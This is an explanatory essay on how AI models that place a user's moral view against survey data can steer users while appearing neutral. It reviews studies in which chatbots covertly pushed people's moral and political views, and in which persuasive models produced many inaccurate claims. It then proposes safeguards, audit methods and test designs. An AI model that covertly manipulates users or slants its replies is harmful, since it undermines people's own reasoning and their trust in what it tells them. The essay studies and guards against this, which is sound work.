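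Each main position should get about the same space, usually enough for its one or two strongest reasons. A popular view doesn't need more words to explain than an unpopular one, and the percentages already show how popular it is. Where support is very unequal, the assistant should say so early on to avoid false balance.

The assistant should ask which reason weighs most after the user has read the reasons but before any percentages appear, so that the user can judge the arguments without knowing which are popular. No experiment has tested this order on moral questions, but the recommendation follows from the evidence that figures sway people. The assistant should ask only once, allow "a different reason" as an answer, and skip the question if the user is in a hurry.

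Suppose a user in the United States writes, "I think eating meat is fine as long as the animals had a good life. Am I wrong?" The assistant could reply:

"People who have thought hard about this disagree. Some believe it's wrong to kill an animal for food when you could eat something else, because the animal loses the rest of its life, however well it has lived. Others agree with you that what matters is how animals live and die, and point out that many farm animals would never have existed if nobody ate meat. Others think human needs and traditions matter more than the interests of animals. Some people don't consider it a moral issue and think everyone should choose their own diet. Most meat sold in the US comes from large intensive farms, so it may not meet your condition. Which of these reasons matters most to you, or is it a different one?"

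If the user answers that what matters is whether the animal had a good life, the assistant can offer an objection from each side. A vegetarian would ask why giving an animal a good life entitles anyone to kill it. Someone who puts human needs first would ask why a poor family should pay more for meat.

The assistant can then offer to add survey figures. If the user wants them, it has to find figures on moral views rather than diets. In 2023, 4% of US adults told Gallup that they were vegetarian and 1% that they were vegan, but some people eat meat and believe it is wrong, and some people avoid meat for their health, so these figures don't show how many people share the user's moral view.

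## How a reply that looks neutral can still steer

Before an assistant can show users where their view sits, someone has to choose a survey, a population, and which reasons to give and in what order. Those choices can push users toward one answer even if every sentence in the reply is true and the assistant never says who is right.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant informs people when it gives them accurate, relevant material without favoring a conclusion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as altering someone's "belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". By that definition good information persuades too, so the word is more useful if kept for attempts to bring someone to a particular conclusion. Such attempts can be honest, as when a friend says "I think you're wrong, and here's why".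 The friend is open about the aim, and you can examine the reasons.

Manipulation bypasses or misleads a person's reasoning, but it doesn't require false statements. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can win only if people are able to consider reliable information about many positions. An assistant that gives reliable information about one position and little about the others takes that ability away.

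A designer can ask whether users would object if they learned how the assistant had put its reply together. A user who turned against assisted dying because disabled patients might feel pressure to die still has that reason after learning that the assistant selected it, but would rightly feel misled if what changed their mind was the least favorable of six polls. This can happen without bad intentions, for example if the assistant tends to pick the most striking number.

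### True figures in a slanted reply

Suppose a user in the United States writes that assisted dying is wrong and asks how many people agree. An assistant could reply:

"Most Americans don't share your view. In 2024, 71% told Gallup that the law should let doctors end an incurably ill patient's life painlessly if the patient and family ask. Even among Catholics, 59% told Pew that it's morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Supporters point out that some dying patients suffer terribly and that adults have a right to make decisions about their own lives. Some opponents just feel it's wrong. Would you really want someone you love to go on suffering?"

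The figures are real, but the reply steers in six ways:

- **Population.** Catholics appear because their answer is surprising. White evangelicals, 60% of whom call the practice wrong, don't appear at all.
- **Question wording.** The user made a moral claim, and Gallup's 71% is about the law. Its question about morality in the same month found much less support.
- **Order.** The user learns which side is losing before reading any arguments.
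- **Omitted positions.** The 59% makes Catholics who don't consider it a moral issue look like supporters.
- **Quality of arguments.** Supporters get two reasons and opponents get a feeling.
- **Follow-up question.** It presses only on the user's side. A supporter could just as well face a question about a patient who asks to die so as not to be a burden.

A fairer reply would give two reasons on each side before any figures. It would then quote Pew's question and report all three answers: 35% morally wrong, 34% morally acceptable and 29% not a moral issue. It could end, "Would you like to see how other groups answered, or go further into the reasons on either side?"

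The second reply could still influence users, since people tend to move toward a view when they can see that most others hold it. But it gives users the same material whether they agree or disagree with the assistant's designer.

### A chatbot with a hidden direction

The main evidence that a chatbot can seem neutral while steering people on moral questions comes from a study in Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After first rating each act, participants spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

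In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and chose a direction at random for a 5. Its instructions were to use questions and selected considerations while sounding respectful and neutral. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

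| Ratings | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed toward leniency (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed toward leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The shift toward strictness was larger, but it is based on only 26 people, because the other 21 had not rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to push the ratings up. The abstract describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Participants' views on how severely to punish the people in the scenarios changed much less consistently.

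Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This conclusion goes beyond the data, because the researchers do not report asking participants directly whether the chatbot had been trying to change anyone's mind. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats.

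A bigger problem is regression to the mean. When people rate an act again, unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if nobody persuades them. Someone who gives an act a 9 today might give it an 8 tomorrow. Apart from the random pushes from 5, every push in the study was also toward the middle of the scale.

The researchers respond by splitting the small-talk acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly in the few minutes between the first two ratings, while the ratings the chatbot had pushed did. This is good evidence that the immediate shifts were more than regression to the mean.

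The reply is weaker for the two weeks that followed. The high ratings in the small-talk rounds fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings pushed toward leniency stayed roughly where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the unpushed ratings were moving closer to the pushed ones, so some of the lasting leniency is probably regression. The fairest test would compare the total change from first rating to last for pushed and unpushed acts that started equally high, but the paper does not report that comparison.

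The small talk is also a poor comparison because five minutes of balanced discussion might have moderated people's ratings too, by making them think of circumstances they had missed. The study shows that a conversation with a hidden direction can move moral ratings, but it doesn't show how much of the movement came from the direction and how much from discussion itself.

### Why facts persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three UK experiments in which 76,977 people in total discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

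The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

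When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They estimate that a chatbot combining every method that worked would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The errors seem to come from saying so much, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

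Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied AI persuasion of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland (summarized by Vargiu and Nai, 2025, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success. The researchers told the models to stick to facts, but the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

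Giving more facts does not always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Their first experiment used Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to give information, which slightly increased the persuasive effect of three models but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

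The main lesson for designers is that a dry, factual style does not prevent a reply from steering users. A reply full of statistics may look more neutral than an emotional appeal and still be more persuasive.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and paid people to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks.

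One group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of these groups also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for a basic income, the researchers estimated an effect of 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 points for the open conversation.

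The covert assistant had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did raise the subject, it usually wrote only a sentence or two. After adjusting for people who never encountered its arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation.

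The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This is a more direct check of whether users notice covert steering than the one in Hong Kong, and it suggests that some do.

These results are reassuring about assistants slipping politics into travel plans, but less so about replies to moral questions, because a user who asks about assisted dying has already raised the topic and the whole reply is about it.

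A smaller test in the same study comes closer to that situation. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a more positive picture and the rest a balanced account of the pros and cons. The positive version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Unlike the small talk in Hong Kong, the balanced account covered the same subject, so the difference must come from the slant.

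Even this test needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had told the assistant to favor one side. An AI that joins a political conversation for another purpose may not change anyone's position. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested better ways to word messages in divisive online discussions. The discussions improved, and participants' policy positions stayed the same.

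There is therefore good evidence that one-sided information can shift the views of people discussing a topic with an assistant. The claim that an accidental slant in a placement would do the same is an inference, because none of these experiments used survey figures about a moral question. A short reply not designed to persuade would probably have a smaller effect.

### Leanings that nobody asked for

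Two studies of religion from May 2026 show that models can treat positions unevenly without being told to. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with a simulated user who had belonged to one religion for life, felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. Each model received all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions, with atheism and agnosticism counted as religions. Another model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

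For each religion, they then calculated

directional preference = J − L

where J is the average rating when the user wants to join the religion and L is the average when the user wants to leave it. If replies to people joining average 4.8 and replies to people leaving average 4.0, the preference is 0.8 in the religion's favor. A model that urges caution on everyone to the same degree scores zero.

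No model openly argued for a change of religion, but all of them treated religious views unevenly. On average they favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The models often disagreed with each other, and some favored Buddhism while others disfavored it. Six people checked 28 of the ratings and mostly agreed with the model that had assigned them.

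Israelsen and colleagues point out that unequal treatment isn't always bias. Some religions don't accept new members, and some are harder to leave than others. One model warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report a high psychological cost of leaving. If that is accurate, the user should hear it, and an assistant that removed the warning to even out its scores would be less helpful. The study used essentially one kind of question and did not measure whether the replies influenced anyone.

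*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examines what models leave out. The researchers asked 27 models 150 everyday questions on subjects such as forgiveness, marriage and honesty. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. In a survey of 1,125 US adults, people typically said an answer to such questions would "maybe" refer to religion.

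The gap is smaller than it looks because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between models and people. The 8% therefore doesn't describe moral advice in general. The paper also contradicts itself by listing grief both among the topics where models mentioned religion more and among those where they mentioned it least. One of the researchers is affiliated with the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the work.

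Public expectations are an imperfect guide to what an answer should include. One of the 150 questions is how old the universe is. A model answered 13.8 billion years, and the paper counts the lack of creation stories as an omission, though including them could create false balance. But religious views are among the main positions on whether someone has a duty to forgive an unfaithful spouse, so an answer that mentions only therapy and communication leaves out a large part of the disagreement.

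### Safeguards

Designers can prevent much of this by choosing the sources in advance. They can prepare a table of surveys with the exact questions, dates, populations and results, and have ordinary software insert the figures into the reply. The model then can't pick a poll after reading the user's view. Designers can also settle on a set of arguments for each position once people on every side have reviewed them.

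Instructing the model is a weaker safeguard than fixing its sources. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* relies on instructions to limit the risks of voter information chatbots, and these are easy to write and change. But the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments were instructed to stick to facts and still made inaccurate claims. Fixed sources also have a drawback, because whoever compiles the table decides what every user can see. The designer should publish the rule for including a survey so that critics can point out what is missing.

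The assistant still has to make some choices, and it should tell the user about those that affect the result. It could write, "I used Pew's survey because Pew asked about morality. Gallup asks about the law and finds more support." This gives the user something to check, unlike a general warning that AI may be biased.

General warnings also have mixed effects. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. But the chatbot in their experiment was correcting misconceptions about economics, so the suspicion also made people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. Teng and colleagues cite another study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

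Logs let others check for steering that a single user can't see. For each reply, the log should record the survey, population, arguments, order, follow-up question and the model's instructions. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Steering may not be visible in one reply, so auditors need to compare many. They can pose first as a user who thinks assisted dying is wrong and then as one who thinks it is acceptable, much as Israelsen and colleagues reversed each pair of religions. Both users should get the same table, equally strong arguments and equally demanding follow-up questions. Auditors can do this with test accounts, so the designer doesn't have to record real users' moral views.

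When users can switch to another population, the assistant should offer everyone the same list of groups, whatever their view. Many users will never open the list, so offering it doesn't excuse a slanted default. Others may look for a group that agrees with them and stop there, which is a good reason to keep the national figure on screen beside the figure for the group they choose.

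## Testing whether the reply works

Users should be free to change their view for a good reason, so a test of whether a placement succeeds has to look at outcomes other than whether their views stay the same. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains that a developer could train an assistant to have no effect on people's opinions, but that assistant would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

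### Five outcomes

A placement should leave users with an accurate idea of what others think. Researchers can ask participants what share of US adults gave each of Pew's three answers on assisted dying, and average the errors. Someone who guesses 50, 30 and 20 percent when the real figures are 35, 34 and 29 is off by 15, 4 and 9 points, or about 9 on average. A test right after the reply mostly measures whether people remember numbers they have just read, so a test some weeks later is more informative. Replies without numbers will do worse on this measure by design, so researchers need other measures too.

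After reading the reply, users should be able to give reasons for and against their view. Researchers can ask participants for the best reason and the strongest objection, then have people who hold each position rate the answers without knowing which reply each participant saw. Raters may reward fluent writing, and participants can repeat a list of reasons they don't understand. It is harder to fake an answer about a changed case, such as a patient who has depression instead of a terminal illness.

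Some users will change their minds, but as a group they should not drift toward whatever majority view the reply shows. To measure drift, researchers can ask for a rating from 0 (never acceptable) to 100 (always acceptable) before and after the reply. The average change can be zero even when every rating changes, as when half the participants move ten points toward the majority and half move ten points away. Movement toward the majority isn't always conformity, because the majority may have better reasons.

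Researchers can ask participants who faced a decision whether they later regret their choice. This is a weak measure, because people tend to defend choices they can't undo, and someone can be content with a choice that wronged another person. In the medical trials, decision aids reduced decisional conflict but made no difference to regret.

The last outcome is whether people feel they decided for themselves. Participants can rate a statement such as "I made up my own mind about this", but they may not notice what influenced them, as most participants in the first footbridge experiment did not. A high rating is therefore reassuring only if the same group also shows little drift.

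### An experiment with five arms

An experiment on assisted dying could assign participants at random to one of five arms:

| Arm | What participants see |
| --- | --- |
| No reply | A short text on an unrelated subject |
| Verdict | A statement that assisted dying is acceptable (half the arm) or wrong (the other half), with one reason |
| Balanced summary | Two reasons on each side, without numbers |
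| Placement | A survey's question, population, date and results, with the participant's answer marked |
| Placement with reasons | The balanced summary, followed by the placement |

Everyone first answers the survey question and rates the practice. Placing a user's view requires that answer, and the group that gets no reply answers too because being asked can itself make people think. That group also shows how much ratings change on their own, for example through regression to the mean.

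The balanced summary and the placement with reasons should state the reasons in identical words. The two arms then differ only in the survey material, so a difference in outcomes must come from it. Comparing the placements with and without reasons shows what the reasons add.

Some participants have to see a majority that accepts assisted dying, and others a majority that rejects it. If everyone saw an accepting majority, a rise in ratings could mean conformity, or that people become more accepting when they think about the question. Many conformity experiments vary the majority by inventing percentages. Using real figures from different populations is better because it gives nobody a false belief and keeps the reply close to what an assistant would show. Answers to Pew's question differ enough between groups to make this possible, since most White evangelical Protestants call assisted dying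 wrong and most atheists call it acceptable.

Suppose ratings rise by 4 points among people who see the atheists' answers and fall by 2 among people who see the evangelicals' answers. If both sets of answers influence participants equally, the movement toward the majority view shown is (4 − (−2)) / 2 = 3 points, and the general movement toward acceptance is (4 + (−2)) / 2 = 1 point. The influence may well be unequal, because participants also react to the group's identity, and an atheist might deliberately move away from evangelicals' views. Researchers should therefore use several populations on each side, such as those of other countries, and record which participants belong to the group they saw.

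A follow-up about four weeks later shows which effects last. In earlier studies, some shifts lasted and others mostly faded within weeks, so they give no reliable rule. The delay also gives participants time to forget the figures, discuss the question and perhaps regret a decision. Some will not come back, and if more drop out of one arm than another, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Participants should see the national figures only after the follow-up.

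### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people per arm is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, as a Cohen's d. With a two-sided 5 percent level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no real effect, z₁ is 1.96. With 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d, z₂ is 0.84.

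A sensible effect size (d) is 0.13, the effect of a national opinion chart in Holder and Bearfield's second experiment. Detecting it takes 2 × 2.8² / 0.13², or about 930 people per arm and 4,650 across all five arms. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample, so detecting a larger effect of d = 0.2 would take only about 390 people per arm, or just under 2,000 in all.

If a fifth of the participants skip the follow-up, the researchers have to recruit about 1,160 per arm to keep 930. If they compare each of the four replies with no reply and want to keep the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5 percent, they can test each comparison at 1.25 percent, which takes about 1,320 per arm. Adjusting for the first rating lowers the number needed, because it explains much of why people differ on the second. If the two ratings correlate at r, the researchers need only 1 − r² times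 as many people, so a correlation of 0.7 cuts 930 to about 470.

If an arm of 930 people is split between two versions that show opposite majorities, each version gets 465 people. That is enough if each version shifts views by 0.13 in opposite directions, because the two groups then end up 0.26 apart, and detecting that difference takes about 230 people per version.

A designer who hopes to find no drift needs a different calculation, because a real effect can miss statistical significance. The researchers must decide beforehand how much drift is too small to matter, then check that the data rule out anything larger. Ruling out a drift of 0.13 in either direction takes about 1,010 people per arm with the standard equivalence test (two one-sided tests at 5 percent, with 80 percent power), assuming the true drift is zero.

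### Asking both sides about the text

Designers can't run such an experiment for every new draft, but they can test the text of a reply with less work. Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of an issue should say that the reply fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a procedure. They first discard any reply if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the rest, they choose the reply with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. To test it, they had 7,434 Americans state their position on political issues such as abortion and gun control, then rate AI replies to questions adapted from Reddit posts. The scores run from 0 (strongly disapprove)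 to 1 (strongly approve), and these are averages over 20 issues:

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |

If these were four replies to a single question, the balanced one would pass. GPT-5.4's default reply would fail because liberals approve of it much more than conservatives do. Grok's reply is as even as the balanced one, but it would also fail because both sides approve of the balanced reply more.

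In an issue-by-issue comparison of eight replies, the balanced one was best in 60% of cases, and no other reply was best in more than 15%. It was short, with one paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging trade-offs. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of a reply that took their side, but on abortion it was 26% lower among conservatives. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to including the other side at all. Participants who disliked a reply also complained about cost-benefit analysis of moral problems, which some found dehumanizing.

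The study did not test placements, but a designer could use the same procedure to compare drafts of the reasons in a placement. The designer would still need to check the facts, because both sides may approve of a reply that gives a wrong percentage.

The main objection is that the result depends on who counts as a side. On abortion, the researchers used two sides, legal in all or most cases and illegal in all or most cases, but Pew's question on assisted dying has three answers. Suppose a reply scores 0.70 with people who call the practice wrong, 0.80 with those who call it acceptable and 0.50 with those who say it isn't a moral issue. The last two groups make up 34% and 29% of adults, so a designer who merges them gets a combined score of (34 × 0.80 + 29 × 0.50) / 63 = 0.66. That is close to 0.70, so the reply looks nearly even despite the third group's score of 0.50. Adding sides is also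 a problem, because requiring equal approval gives a tiny group as much influence over the text as a huge one, and a reply would need the approval of defenders of slavery if they counted as a side.

Stray and colleagues limit this problem by choosing issues on which Americans are closely divided and by defining the sides separately for each issue. They note that the method can handle more than two sides, or approval in proportion to each side's size, but somebody still has to choose the sides. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable and that developers can only approximate it. On that view, approval scores are useful for comparing two drafts but can't show that either is neutral.

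### Paired prompts

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints. For example, one prompt might ask for a case for legal assisted dying and the other for a case against it. A model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and a Claude model grades the replies. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the grader checks whether both prompts get answers of similar depth and quality, whether the replies acknowledge opposing views, and how often the tested model refuses.

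Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported the first results, which Anthropic has since updated for its own models:

| Published | Even-handedness scores |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 98.3%, Claude Mythos 5 94.9% |

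The September scores are for the models run without the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. The company occasionally revises the test, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 mainly in humorous stories with a political message and in requests to persuade the user, neither of which resembles a user asking whether their moral view is right.

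The company's own model is also the grader, and a high score doesn't mean people on both sides are equally happy with the replies. When Stray and colleagues asked people about Claude Opus 4.6, a close relative of the models in the April row, its default replies scored 0.64 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals. Grok 4 scored 96% on the paired test, but people on both sides gave its successor's replies low marks. Paired prompts can detect unequal treatment, but two equally poor replies will pass. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

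Designers should also include angry and distressed users in their tests, because the tone of a prompt matters. In OpenAI's own test, its models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. People in the approval study also gave lower marks to replies to charged prompts.

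### Models as judges

A designer with written rules can have one model check whether another follows them. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in a developer's published rules, the developer's model answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. When each developer's own model was the judge, compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

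Some failures were the judges' mistakes. One OpenAI rule requires the assistant to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A judge with the rule "Do not say which moral answer is right" might similarly penalize an assistant for saying that slavery was wrong. Designers should read a sample of the judge's decisions, particularly the failures, and use ordinary software for anything it can check, such as whether a percentage matches the survey.

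Models that answer neutrally may also stop being neutral when they judge arguments. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that people disagree about. Each model answered the questions, compared arguments for the two sides, and took part in debates that another copy of the model judged. On moral dilemmas, the share of neutral responses was 34 to 69 percentage points lower when the models compared two arguments than when they answered directly. On controversial questions, it was at least 79 points lower.

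Part of this drop may be harmless. A judge can prefer the better-written argument without favoring its conclusion, and the researchers found that the models did consider the quality of reasoning. But the choice of judge also made a large difference. Whichever models debated, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in about 10% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in more than 60%. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer should still test the judge separately, use judges from more than one developer and compare their decisions with those of people on each side.

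### Signs of failure

Once the assistant is in use, designers can look for these failures:

| Failure | Signs | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented statistics | A percentage has no source, or changes when someone asks again | Software compares every figure with the stored survey table |
| Outdated surveys | The reply omits the date, or a newer poll asked the same question | Each survey in the table has a review date |
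| Misread user view | Users correct the answer that the assistant marked for them | Testers write messages with a known view, including quotations and conditional views |
| Drift toward the majority | Ratings rise with one population and fall with another | The five-arm experiment, with several real populations |
| Placement where a plain answer was due | Percentages appear in a reply about slavery or a false medical claim, or the user asks again, "But is it true?" | A fixed list of questions, each with the kind of reply it should get |

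The five-arm experiment can't detect the last failure, because the researchers choose a contested question for it. The fixed list should include the vaccine question, the nurse's dilemma and the pregnant user from earlier, each in several wordings. It also needs questions that do call for a placement, since an assistant that never gave one would otherwise get a perfect score.
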